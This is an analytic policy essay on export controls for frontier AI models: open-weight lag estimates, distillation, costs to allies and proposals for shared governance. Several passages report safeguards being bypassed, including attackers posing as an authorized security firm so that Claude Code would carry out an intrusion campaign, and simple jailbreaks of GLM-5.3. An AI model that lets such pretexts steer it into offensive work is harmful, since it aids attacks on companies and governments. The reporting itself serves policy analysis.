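The most familiar explanation, slow procedure, accounts for part of the gap. If Russia vetoes new entries, nobody can add model weights to the Wassenaar list. But all three groups work by consensus and include Russia, so the consensus rule alone does not prevent strong controls. The 500 series is better evidence. There, like-minded states avoided the Russian veto and coordinated controls on chips and quantum computers but still left out model weights, so they must have had other reasons.

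Disagreement about what to control is a more serious obstacle. A state could restrict the weights, foreign access to a hosted model, or particular outputs, and each would require a different rule. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that the usual debates about chips and weights have obscured the problem of model outputs. According to SIPRI's background paper, states have never agreed which military and security uses of AI are dangerous enough to need especially strict treatment.

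For weights alone, though, a definition seems possible. The missile group built its strictest controls around a rough threshold, covering missiles that can carry 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometers. For frontier models, BIS's repealed rule set a threshold of 10^26 training operations, and the draft from China, a US rival, reportedly uses the same figure. A common threshold would be similarly rough and would soon be out of date.

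The difficulty of verifying transfers also doesn't explain why the list has no entry. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that open weights resemble encryption more than centrifuges, because anyone can copy and distribute them instantly, and that governments should concentrate on hardware. SIPRI notes that officials may need digital forensics to prove that a company sent a model abroad. These are good reasons to expect poor enforcement, but Wassenaar members listed encryption and intrusion software, which are just as easy to copy. The missile group controls technical data and has no inspectors. International inspections of nuclear material strengthen the nuclear suppliers' controls, but they cannot show who has received a design by email.

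Having few suppliers may not make agreement on AI models easier, because earlier controls were agreed among suppliers that needed one another. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) finds that the most capable models come from a few firms in two countries, which together control about 90 percent of the computing power used to develop and run such systems. The nuclear and missile groups also began small, with seven members each, but those members needed one another because a buyer refused by one could turn to the next. The United States likewise needed the Netherlands and Japan when it restricted chipmaking equipment, because China could have bought tools from their companies instead.

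The United States gains little by persuading allies such as Norway or Italy to control model weights, because no ally has models that are close substitutes for the best American ones. An agreement would still help to stop allied data centers from passing on the copies they hold, but the United States already claims legal authority over those copies. China is the supplier that could undercut American controls, and it does not belong to the Wassenaar Arrangement.

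The remaining explanation, conflicting interests, best fits the comparison with nuclear controls. The United States and the Soviet Union were enemies when they helped found the Nuclear Suppliers Group, but both already had nuclear weapons and neither wanted more countries to get them. They could agree because the controls applied mainly to others. With frontier models, the United States and China each worry most about what the other might gain. American officials want to keep advanced AI from the Chinese military, while Chinese companies win foreign users by publishing their models' weights. A control list that satisfied the United States would mainly target China, which would then have no reason to help write it.

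Most other countries have their own reasons to avoid controls. They buy access to frontier models, and they saw in the June shutdown how quickly they could lose it. A Polish or Indian official asked to support adding model weights to the Wassenaar control list could reasonably expect the change to restrict their own country's companies before anyone else's.

Three groups are a small sample, and the nuclear suppliers could build on a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. AI has no such treaty. If the explanation is right, China and the United States should find it easiest to agree where both fear the same third parties, such as criminals who want models to write malicious code. Both have already moved in that direction separately, China with the cyber entries in its draft and the United States with its June order to Anthropic.

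## What do controls on models achieve, and what do they cost abroad?

Because there are few international rules, a government's control on a model covers little beyond what its own companies supply, so its effect depends on what foreigners can get elsewhere. A government might want to deny a rival some capability permanently, delay the rival, prevent misuse by criminals and hostile states, or gain leverage over companies and other governments.

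The evidence from 2026 suggests that a control on a frontier model can delay access to its capabilities by a few months at most. It gives officials a lot of leverage over an American developer but does little to prevent misuse by people who can use an open-weight model instead. Allies bear much of the burden.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

A control on a closed model loses most of its value once anyone can download an equally capable model. The machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka measured how long that takes in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). For each major open-weight release, Raschka counted back from the day the weights became public to the day a publicly available closed model first scored at least as high on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models from different years on one scale.

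Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, 2026. The model scored 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. It was still the best open-weight model on December 3, when the lag had grown to 93 days. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. The lag at release varied a lot among earlier flagship models, with 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and 130 for DeepSeek-R1.

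The research group Epoch AI found a longer lag in cybersecurity. In October 2026, Jaeho Lee and Alexander Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, compared models on a cyber version of the group's capability index. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains that this version adds 34 cybersecurity benchmarks, because the general index contains almost none. Each model gets a capability score C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope a. The expected result is

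score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

so a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should get half the available marks. The researchers choose the value of C that best fits the model's actual results.

Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model at the time, scored 160, between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162), according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. The leading closed models had reached 171. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 165 and a slope of 0.2, a model at 160 would be expected to score about 27 percent and a model at 171 about 77 percent, so a gap of 11 points can matter a great deal. Mantell and Stewart warn that some of the scores rest on only a few tests.

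Raschka's figure of three months and Epoch's of six to seven differ mainly because they measure different abilities. Epoch AI reports that open-weight models have trailed by an average of four months on its general index since January 2026, close to Raschka's result. Open-weight developers seem to be further behind in hacking than in most other abilities.

The timing of the two estimates also matters. Epoch published its figure before the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro were available, and it counted back from October, although Z.ai had launched GLM-5.3 in August. Counting back from August would give four or five months.

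The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, measures the lag as the time between the release of a closed model and the release of an open-weight model that matches it. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier. On simulated company networks, where a model has to carry out a long attack by itself, it matched one released almost seven months earlier. AISI treated the network result as weaker evidence because it used fewer networks than tasks.

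AISI found in December that the lag was roughly unchanged. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the two models did about equally well on three new simulated networks, though neither completed the hardest one. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the open-weight model, came out 148 days after Mythos 5, which was released on June 9.

All of these estimates could understate the lag. Raschka notes that closed developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Developers can also tune models for tests whose questions are public. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. In July, a joint British and American assessment gave Kimi K3 an overall cyber score of 32.2 percent, against an average of 76.2 percent for top US models (Shen 2026, *China’s Kimi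 K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). On Raschka's general index, the same model was only 95 days behind at release.

### How much time can a control buy?

If an open-weight model catches up L days after a closed model's release, and the closed model was on sale for s days before the control began, the longest possible delay is

delay = L − s

For Mythos 5, L was 148 days on AISI's tests and s was 3, which gives a delay of 145 days. If Lutnick had kept the June requirement indefinitely and it had worked perfectly, that level of cyber ability would still have been held back for less than five months. For general ability, the delay could be closer to the 64 days between Fable 5.1 and Kimi K3.1 Pro. The delay is zero for anyone who can buy an equally good model from another company.

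A few months can still be valuable if defenders use them. AISI calls the lag "preparation time" because defenders with access to the best closed models can use it to get ready. Anthropic tried to provide this time in April 2026 by giving Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, an Anthropic study by Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), reports that those partners found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. By late September the researchers considered the head start over, because GLM-5.3 had strong abilities of the same kind. The limited release had therefore given defenders about five months, without an export control.

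Finding a flaw doesn't protect users until they receive the repair. Epoch researchers gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that the makers of the Firefox browser had published but not yet sent to users. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that the model turned them into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. A five-month head start may be long enough for a browser that updates itself but far too short for a hospital with old equipment.

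The June order was a less effective use of time than the earlier limited release. Defenders lost access to Mythos 5 for two weeks, and those abroad lost it for longer, while attackers who already had another model lost nothing.

### Ways around a control

| Route | What the foreign user gets | What a license requirement on one developer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Rival supplier | Access to a similar model | Nothing, unless the government also restricts the rival |
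| Published weights | A permanent copy of a similar model | Nothing |
| Resold access | The controlled model's answers, through someone else's account | Make the resale unlawful, though the developer still has to detect it |
| Distillation | A new model with some of the same abilities | Limit further collection, but not recover answers already collected |
| Theft | A permanent copy of the controlled model | Little directly, though license conditions can require better security |

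These routes suit different organizations. A company in Toronto that needs help with contracts can switch to a rival supplier in an afternoon. A foreign laboratory that wants to compete with Anthropic gains more from distillation or theft.

Trusted recipients can also leak weights. In February 2023, Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them online. That model was not controlled, but the leak supports BIS's argument that a single diversion can be enough to defeat a control. It also supports the security conditions in BIS's 2025 license exception for weights, because those conditions addressed theft and leaks more directly than a list of permitted countries could.

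### Can a control prevent misuse?

A control on a closed model prevents misuse only by people who need that model, and by the autumn of 2026 many did not. Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of attempts, depending on the technique. The techniques were simple, and they failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this comparison, but other testers got similar results with Z.ai's previous model. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber or dual-use biology tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI set it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

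A criminal may prefer a weaker open model that complies to a stronger closed model that refuses. Open models are also cheap. AISI estimated that a long simulated attack cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 with the Claude models they most resembled.

Open-weight models still fail at much of what the best closed models can do. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that the security firm Irregular found GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once. This was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, but the leading models did better. Z.ai, the model's developer, claimed in August that GLM-5.3 beat Fable 5 on CyberGym, a test of finding real software flaws. SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities*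 (2026) notes that it did worse than Western models on other security and coding tests. A control on the most capable closed models could therefore prevent, for a few months, some attacks by people who have no other way to carry them out.

Hosted models have been misused too. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that attackers it believed to be backed by the Chinese state had used its Claude Code tool against about 30 companies and government bodies. Claude carried out 80 to 90 percent of the operation, and the attackers got past its safeguards by posing as a security firm doing authorized tests. Anthropic already barred customers in China, so a legal ban on foreign users would have added little. A provider has to monitor activity to catch users who lie about who they are, and Anthropic could do so because the model ran on its own servers.

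### How much distillation is there?

The public figures on distillation come mostly from the companies whose models were copied. In the most detailed account, published in February 2026, Anthropic said that three Chinese laboratories had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Some of the traffic came through commercial resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. The same month, OpenAI told a House committee that people linked to DeepSeek had hidden behind third-party services to reach its models, and Google described a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts aimed at copying Gemini's reasoning. In April, the White House science office accused groups based mainly in China of distilling American models on an industrial scale.

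Outsiders can't check the companies' account records, and American developers benefit if the government restricts Chinese competitors. Even so, the figures illustrate why distillation is hard to regulate. If each of the 16 million exchanges contained 1,000 tokens, they would total 16 billion tokens, about 0.1 percent of the 14.8 trillion on which DeepSeek trained its V3 model. That is probably far below the 10 percent share at which BIS's 2025 rule began to count distillation.

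A small amount of data can still be useful, because developers use it late in training to teach a model specific skills, such as writing code or using software tools. No one knows how much of the progress of open-weight models comes from distillation. If the share is large, limits on bulk access might lengthen the lag. But the laboratories in Anthropic's account were already breaking its terms of use, so better detection would probably help more than another prohibition.

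### Khawam's chokepoints

Joe Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, but that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. The loss of control is hard to dispute, but whether export controls can still work has to be tested at each possible chokepoint.

Controls can limit the supply of chips for training, and a laboratory cannot publish a frontier model it was unable to build. Chips are physical, and few companies make them. Michael Aaron Cody (2026), in *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold*, is otherwise critical of controls on AI but accepts that limits on advanced chipmaking equipment have slowed China's access to computing power. Despite the restrictions, Chinese laboratories have kept publishing models a few months behind the frontier.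 The lag might have been shorter without the controls, but on Epoch's general index it only grew from about three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026. Chip controls may help to preserve a lead of that size, but they have not made it much longer.

Controlling the chips needed to run a published model looks less promising. At two bytes per parameter, the weights of Moonshot's Kimi K3 take up 5.6 terabytes. An Nvidia H200 chip has 141 gigabytes of memory, so the full model needs about 40 of them, or about 10 if the user compresses the weights to half a byte per parameter. Few criminals own 40 such chips, but many could rent them. The November 2026 rule on foreign data centers applies only above the equivalent of roughly 760 high-end chips. The rule can hinder training a model or serving millions of users, but it will hardly affect someone running a single copy.

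Companies that rent out chips or host open-weight models might do more to prevent misuse. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026), a commentary in favor of abandoning export controls that miss their aims, argues that firms providing access to models are often best placed to act against misuse. A cloud company that offers GLM-5.3 as a service can watch for attacks and close accounts, which Z.ai cannot do for copies it has given away. But a customer who rents bare chips and installs the model privately would escape most of this monitoring.

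Controls are most effective just before a model is published, when a government can still stop every copy at once. For the strongest open-weight models, that government is China's, which has proposed to license first releases. The United States has only indirect tools. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, July 2026) predicted that the Trump administration would put some Chinese technology companies on the Entity List, which names foreign organizations that need a license to receive American goods and technology. Listing a laboratory could cut it off from chips, but would not stop anyone from downloading the models it had already published. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that Washington also debated a ban on open weights and decided against it.

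Khawam's claim therefore holds up reasonably well for chips and hosted services, though controls there slow the spread of models and do not stop it. Just Security raises a more basic doubt about American strategy, which for most of a decade has assumed that the country can stay ahead by controlling access to key technologies. It argues that this strategy may be wrong about where the chokepoints are. The 2026 figures support that doubt more for models than for chips.

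### Could the June controls have lasted?

Cody argues that the restrictions on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 did little for national security because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 remained available. OpenAI rated that model's cyber ability as "high." In an AISI test, GPT-5.5 completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in one of ten attempts. The attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. Cody also argues that the restrictions gave OpenAI an advantage and deprived American defenders of a good tool.

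The models were similar, but Mythos Preview, the predecessor of the restricted models, completed the same attack more often than GPT-5.5, and Epoch AI judged it a major advance in building exploits. Officials could reasonably think that Mythos 5 would help an attacker more than GPT-5.5 would. Cody's argument is stronger for the abilities in Amazon's report, because most of them concerned finding flaws, and weaker models could find the same flaws. No one can know how long the restrictions would have held, because Lutnick withdrew them after 18 days.

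Defenders of the order can reply that a short pause was enough. By the time Fable 5 returned, the government had gained a new classifier against Amazon's technique and promises of closer cooperation from Anthropic. But officials may not have needed to shut down two models to get these gains, since Anthropic denies that it ever refused a repair. A deadline for the repair, with a shutdown if Anthropic missed it, might have achieved the same result without interrupting anyone's work.

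The order's clearest effect was to give the government leverage over American developers. Anthropic kept consulting the government about Mythos 5's foreign users after the license requirement ended. OpenAI staggered the release of GPT-5.6 in late June at the administration's request. HSF Kramer asks how voluntary such cooperation can be after what happened to Anthropic, and suggests that companies in this position may do better by negotiating than by suing.

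Threatening to cut off access to a model gives a country leverage over a foreign government only while that government has no good substitute, and each threat gives the government a reason to find one.

### Who bore the costs abroad

When Anthropic switched off Fable 5, foreign and American customers lost access at the same time. Foreign customers had less reason to expect it back because the order was aimed at them, while Americans could hope to regain access through a nationality check. HSF Kramer reports that Anthropic changed its privacy policy during the shutdown to say it may collect data on users' citizenship and nationality, presumably to comply with the order. The firm advised businesses that depend on American models to review their contracts and plan for a sudden loss of access.

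Legion LegalTech said in its lawsuit that its Canadian developers' loss of access had significantly harmed its business. No court tested that claim, and it is weak evidence of the total harm to foreign users.

The timing was bad for foreign defenders, because in the same month the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that AI was increasing the speed and scale of attacks. Risky Business' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* read the warning as a sign that the agencies no longer thought it possible to keep such abilities from malicious users. As far as public accounts show, the June 26 exemption restored Mythos 5 only to organizations in the United States. A British hospital or a Canadian power company faced the same attackers as its American counterparts, but without the model that some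 of those counterparts had regained.

Critics in the United States worried about trust. *Model Panic*, from the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank that favors limited government, says the 18-day shutdown helped Chinese open-weight developers and revealed a "kill switch" that undermines efforts to sell American AI abroad. The second claim is sound, because the government had shown that it could remove a product from every foreign customer in one evening. The first is plausible but harder to establish. According to Mozilla, by September the best open-weight model was two points behind Fable 5 on a widely used index and cost 30 percent as much. Customers therefore had a cheap alternative, but this does not show how many switched because of the shutdown.

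### How dependent states are responding

Governments that rely on foreign models had begun to pay for alternatives before June 2026. The main programs differ in what they buy.

| Place | Plan | When it became public |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | A €20 billion fund for "gigafactories," very large computing centers for training models | February 2025 |
| United Kingdom | A Sovereign AI Unit with up to £500 million to support domestic AI companies and research | 2025 |
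| India | The IndiaAI Mission, about 104 billion rupees over five years for computing, models and start-ups | March 2024 |
| Japan | About ¥1 trillion over five years for domestic models, according to press reports | December 2025 |
| South Korea | Five teams, each led by a Korean company, chosen to build national models | August 2025 |

The shutdown cannot have caused any of these plans, but it gave their supporters a concrete example of the danger they had described. SK Telecom, the company that some news accounts linked to the dispute over Mythos access, leads one of the South Korean teams.

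The sums are large for public research programs, but they mostly pay for computing power and for models well behind the frontier. Those models have other uses. Mozilla describes a Swiss public consortium that trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the weights, data and code. It also describes a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language no large company has a commercial reason to serve. Such projects give a country skills and some independence, but they would not have replaced Mythos 5 for a bank's security team in June.

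An open-weight model is the more practical fallback for an ally that loses access to American models. A ministry in Warsaw can run one on its own machines, keep its data at home and go on using it after a US cutoff. Open-weight models trail the frontier by a few months, which limits both how much capability a control can deny China and how much an ally loses in a cutoff, provided the ally has the chips and has installed the model in advance. A ministry that waits until the cutoff may need weeks to test a replacement and connect it to its systems.

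The drawback is that the best open-weight models are Chinese, and the best American one is about three months further behind on Raschka's measure. A European or Indian agency that adopts Kimi K3.1 Pro can keep its copy, but Beijing could still block the next version's release. The agency is also responsible for adding safeguards and checking the model for hidden weaknesses.

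## How could powerful models be distributed and overseen by several states together?

Besides paying for national alternatives, states that depend on foreign models could bargain for a say in how suppliers distribute them. Since 2023 researchers have proposed several institutions for this purpose, none of which exists yet. Most of the proposals follow one of four designs.

| Design | Who holds the weights | Who grants access | What outsiders verify | Who stays outside | Why a leading state might join |
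|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier group | Each developer | Each government, under common rules | Very little, beyond reports of refused licenses | Buyers | Rivals stop undercutting its controls |
| Certified national regulation | Each developer | Developers, under national law | Whether a state's regulation meets an international standard | States without certification | Access to markets, without foreign inspectors in its laboratories |
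| Access body | Usually the developer, which sells access to the body | The body's board | Members' promises and users' conduct | States that refuse the conditions | Other states accept limits in return |
| Joint development or custody | A shared institution | The members' board | Security of the site and use of the model | Non-members, probably including a major rival | Shared costs and closer ties with partners |

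### The nuclear bargain

Many of these proposals borrow from the control of nuclear technology. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect their nuclear material. In return, the treaty protects their right to civilian nuclear power. Since 1992 the members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group have generally sold reactors and fuel only to countries that accept inspection of all their nuclear material.

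These inspections, known as safeguards, are largely bookkeeping. A plant operator reports its material, and inspectors weigh and sample the stock, seal containers and install cameras. They then calculate the material unaccounted for (MUF) over a period:

MUF = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kilograms of plutonium, receives 200, ships 190 and ends with 502. That leaves 8 kilograms unaccounted for, which the IAEA treats as roughly enough for a bomb. Part of the gap may be measurement error, but inspectors would want an explanation.

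Comparing opening and closing stocks, as inspectors do for nuclear material, would not reveal a stolen model, because an employee who copies the weights onto a disk leaves the original on the server. Inspectors could instead count chips and monitor large data centers, an approach that *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes as partly analogous to IAEA safeguards. This could show who is training a frontier model but not who holds a finished one, because a copy can run on a few dozen chips.

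The IAEA also runs a fuel bank, in case a supplier cuts a country off for political reasons. Since 2019 it has kept low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan, about enough for one full load of a large reactor. A member state can buy this fuel at the market price if it has lost its supply, cannot find another and has a clean inspection record. The buyer keeps its right to enrich uranium, but the reserve makes it harder to justify building a national enrichment plant, which could also produce material for bombs. No country appears to have drawn on the reserve.

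Ho and colleagues mention the fuel bank as a possible inspiration for a body that supplies AI. The comparison works best for hosted access. A reactor uses up its fuel, so a supplier can withhold later deliveries if the buyer breaks its promises. The developer of a hosted model can also cut off its users, but it loses that power when it releases the weights, as *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) points out. Giving a country the weights is more like giving it an enrichment plant that it can copy at almost no cost.

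A reserve of hosted access would need its own copy of the weights and its own chips. If it only resold access to Anthropic's servers, Lutnick's letter would have shut it down along with everything else. The chips are a manageable problem. Suppose the reserve has to serve 10 million people who each ask for 10 replies a day, and a reply takes 2 × 10^15 operations, as in the earlier example of a trillion-parameter model. That comes to

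10^8 × (2 × 10^15) = 2 × 10^23 operations a day,

or about 2.3 × 10^18 a second. A high-end chip such as Nvidia's H200 is rated at about 2 × 10^15 operations a second. At a quarter of that speed, the reserve would need around 4,600 chips. Long programming tasks would take many more, but the Commerce Department authorized sales of up to 35,000 newer chips to a single company in the Emirates in 2025.

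The legal problem is harder because a copy of American model weights stays under US jurisdiction wherever it goes. A reserve in Japan would therefore be dependable only if the United States promised in advance not to interfere with it. The IAEA's uranium reserve in Kazakhstan does not have this problem, because the IAEA owns the uranium and the original supplier cannot recall it.

### A supplier group with a common list

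The states whose companies make frontier models could form a supplier group and agree on a control list and exemptions. The group would resemble the Nuclear Suppliers Group more than the Wassenaar Arrangement, most of whose members have no frontier models to control. It could start with the United States and China, but states that host large data centers, such as Japan and the United Arab Emirates, would need to join before the group could control copies held abroad.

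Developers would keep their weights, and each government would continue to issue its own licenses. But the governments would tell each other about refusals and consult before approving a sale that another had refused, as members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group do. They would also agree on exemptions before a crisis. These might cover published weights, ordinary hosted use, and hospitals or power companies that use a model to defend their own networks.

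The United States would gain time from a group that included China. Its June order could have delayed the spread of Mythos 5's cyber abilities by less than five months, because a Chinese laboratory caught up. If both governments had restricted models at that level, the delay would have lasted until a supplier outside the group caught up. But China would have to give up some of the open releases that win its companies foreign users. A group of only the United States and its allies would be much easier to form, but it would add little to the American controls.

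The main objection comes from buyers, who fear that a group of suppliers would entrench their dependence. At present a Brazilian company that loses access to an American model can turn to a Chinese one. An effective group would close that route. The nuclear suppliers' record on exemptions also gives buyers reason to worry. In 2008, after American lobbying, the suppliers exempted India, which had never signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, from the rule that a buyer must accept inspection of all its nuclear material. Pakistan, also outside the treaty, has no such exemption.

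Defenders of a supplier group can reply that the dependence already exists and that published rules are better than a letter from one official. This is a good reply if the rules give buyers firm protections, such as notice before a cutoff and a right to keep using an older model. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) proposes safeguards for shared computing facilities that a supplier group could adapt, including open standards, workloads that users can move to another provider, contract terms that protect users' data and model weights, and independent review of who qualifies for access. Without such terms, buyers would be better off with competing suppliers.

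### Trade tied to certified regulation

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) starts from national regulation instead of export licenses. It proposes an International AI Organization that would certify states, rather than companies or models, if their rules for civilian AI and their enforcement of those rules meet an agreed minimum. The closest existing bodies are the International Civil Aviation Organization, the International Maritime Organization and the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering.

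Members would enforce the standard by banning imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from an uncertified state. They could also stop exporting inputs such as advanced chips to that state. After a transition period, a state might have to write these bans into its own law to become certified. Sanctions normally require states to act together each time someone breaks the rules. Trager and colleagues argue that this arrangement reverses that difficulty, because the penalties would apply automatically and states would have to act together to avoid them.

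One advantage of the design for a state with frontier laboratories is that its own regulator would supervise them, while the international body would examine the regulator. The United States, for example, would not have to let inspectors from a rival state near Anthropic's weights. Trager and colleagues warn that some states may still try to use monitoring to obtain technology. The international body could also monitor companies directly as a service to poorer states, so that a country without an AI regulator could still qualify.

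The import ban looks hard to apply. A customs officer can't tell from a car part which model was used to design it. Importers could certify the origin of their AI, but a supplier three steps back might not know which model was used, or might lie. The ban would also give other states weak leverage over the United States. If the European Union refused goods that involved uncertified American models, the refusal would hurt European companies that rely on those models daily.

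A 2025 revision, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, relies more on restricting chips. A country without certified regulation could not import the advanced chips needed to train and run frontier models. This is more practical than tracing the AI behind imported goods, but it gives more leverage to the United States and its partners in the chip industry, which would face little pressure to meet the standard themselves.

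In July 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic each published a less international plan for regulation. According to *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026), all three favored independent testing and a body led by the United States, but they disagreed about the US government's role. Such a body might be quicker to set up than a global organization, but it would put the United States, which cut off foreign users in June, in charge of judging safety for everyone.

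Certification depends on whether regulators can check what developers do. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that states can constrain frontier development and deployment in ways that auditors can verify. That is plausible for tests, security and incident reports. Trager and colleagues exclude AI built under direct state authority for military or intelligence purposes, so Washington could not learn from a certificate what the Chinese military does with a model.

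### A body that gives members access

Ho and colleagues propose a Frontier AI Collaborative, a partnership of governments and companies that would buy or develop advanced AI and distribute it. They compare it to Gavi, which negotiates bulk vaccine contracts for poorer countries. The Collaborative could sign one contract with a developer on behalf of 50 health ministries and pay for models that work in their countries' languages. The developer would probably keep the weights, and the Collaborative's board would decide which organizations could use the service.

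Ho and colleagues also suggest, more tentatively, that access could be a reward for joining a wider agreement. In return for membership, a state might accept stricter regulation of its own developers or limits on military AI. This comes closest to the nuclear bargain. Members could also use the models to protect themselves, including by fixing weak points in critical infrastructure. Anthropic's Project Glasswing had this purpose, but Anthropic chose the partners, and the US government decided which of them could return after the shutdown.

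*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) argues that states with frontier models have a moral reason to pay for such an arrangement, because everyone bears some of the risk from AI and should share the benefits. It adds that many international agreements are better understood as deals. Under the Nagoya Protocol, for example, countries that supply genetic resources can claim part of the benefits from their use. A state with no frontier model could offer sites and electricity for data centers, action against chip smugglers, or a promise to apply the same controls. Poorer states have less to trade, so a Collaborative based only on deals would tend to pass over the countries that need it most.

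States could share more than access. Claire Dennis and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI, in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (2025), also consider sharing resources such as computing power and sharing part of the financial proceeds. Sharing money is the safest of the three because it doesn't give recipients a tool for attacking, for example, a hospital, but it would do little to help a Canadian power company that needs to find flaws in its software this month.

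Critics object that sharing spreads danger, a concern Ho and colleagues take seriously. The most useful systems may also be the easiest to misuse, and each new user creates another way for them to be imitated or stolen. Ho and colleagues answer that members must understand the risks and accept restrictions, especially on moving the weights. Hosted access makes such restrictions feasible. A Collaborative could also give most members a general service and reserve the strongest cyber abilities for named defenders.

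That answer is convincing for translation, medicine or ordinary programming, but weaker for cyber abilities. A member government may run both a hospital system and a hacking unit, and the operator would see only an approved account. The risk also has to be compared with what would happen without sharing, since open-weight models would soon offer similar abilities.

Access may also achieve little by itself. Ho and colleagues point out that many countries lack training, infrastructure and local companies that could put a model to use. For example, a clinic with unreliable electricity gains little from a subscription to Fable 5.

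### Joint development or custody

States could also build or hold the strongest models together. Researchers often call joint development a "CERN for AI," after the European physics laboratory whose member states share the cost of its machines. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* argues that a joint project could spread the high cost of training, and that one institution might be easier to secure than many developers.

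The 2025 revision also contains a plan for a public-private partnership led by the United States and open to its allies. The partnership would train models on a cluster secure enough to resist spying by other states. Users in participating countries could use the models through a central API. The partnership would hold the weights, and its members would decide together on access. China would presumably stay outside, as would most poorer countries unless members chose to share with them.

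Under a custody arrangement, companies would keep training models but deposit the most dangerous ones with a joint institution. Similar arrangements have long been proposed for nuclear technology. In 1946 the United States, which then had the only atomic bombs, proposed an international authority to own or manage the most dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union refused, partly because the United States would have kept its bombs until the controls were working. In the 1950s President Eisenhower proposed an international bank to take custody of fissile material. The IAEA grew out of that proposal, but it became mainly an inspector, and its small fuel bank opened more than 60 years after Eisenhower's proposal.

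This history supports the objection that leaders will not give up control. A company that has spent billions of dollars on a model will resist depositing it, and its government may see the model as a military advantage. The host state also keeps a practical veto, because it can enter the building or cut the power. Members could reduce this problem by keeping encrypted copies in two countries and splitting the key so that unlocking the model would require, for instance, any three of five members. But chips have to work on decrypted weights, so the members would still depend on secure hardware and trustworthy staff at each site.

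The best reply is that leading states need not give up much. The United States could keep ownership of its models and still agree not to cut off a partner without notice and a hearing. It has a commercial reason to agree, because foreign customers will pay more for a service they expect to keep. It might also prefer that allies rely on a joint project rather than install Chinese model weights. Full joint development seems unlikely while American companies can raise the money alone, but limited promises about supply would require much less of them.

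### The designs applied to June 2026

Each design would have changed something different about the order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

| Design | Who would have decided | On what evidence | What foreign users would have kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier group | Lutnick, after informing other members | Amazon's report and members' comments on it | Any use that the group had already exempted |
| Certified regulation | An American regulator | Tests against the agreed standard | The same access as Americans |
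| Access body | Its board for its own users, unless Washington overrode the contract | The body's tests, or the developer's | Contracted access, if the United States had promised to respect it |
| Joint custody | The members' board | Tests on the members' own copy | Members' access until the board voted to end it |

Certification would, in principle, have removed the distinction between foreigners and Americans. A safety standard concerns the model and its safeguards, and Amazon's technique would have worked equally well from Chicago or Toronto, so a regulator would have had reason to suspend Fable 5 for everyone or for nobody. When the regulator later restored access for trusted defenders, a British hospital could have applied on the same terms as an American one. But American export control law would have remained in force. Lutnick could still have sent his letter, and the international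 body could only have reviewed the country's certificate afterwards.

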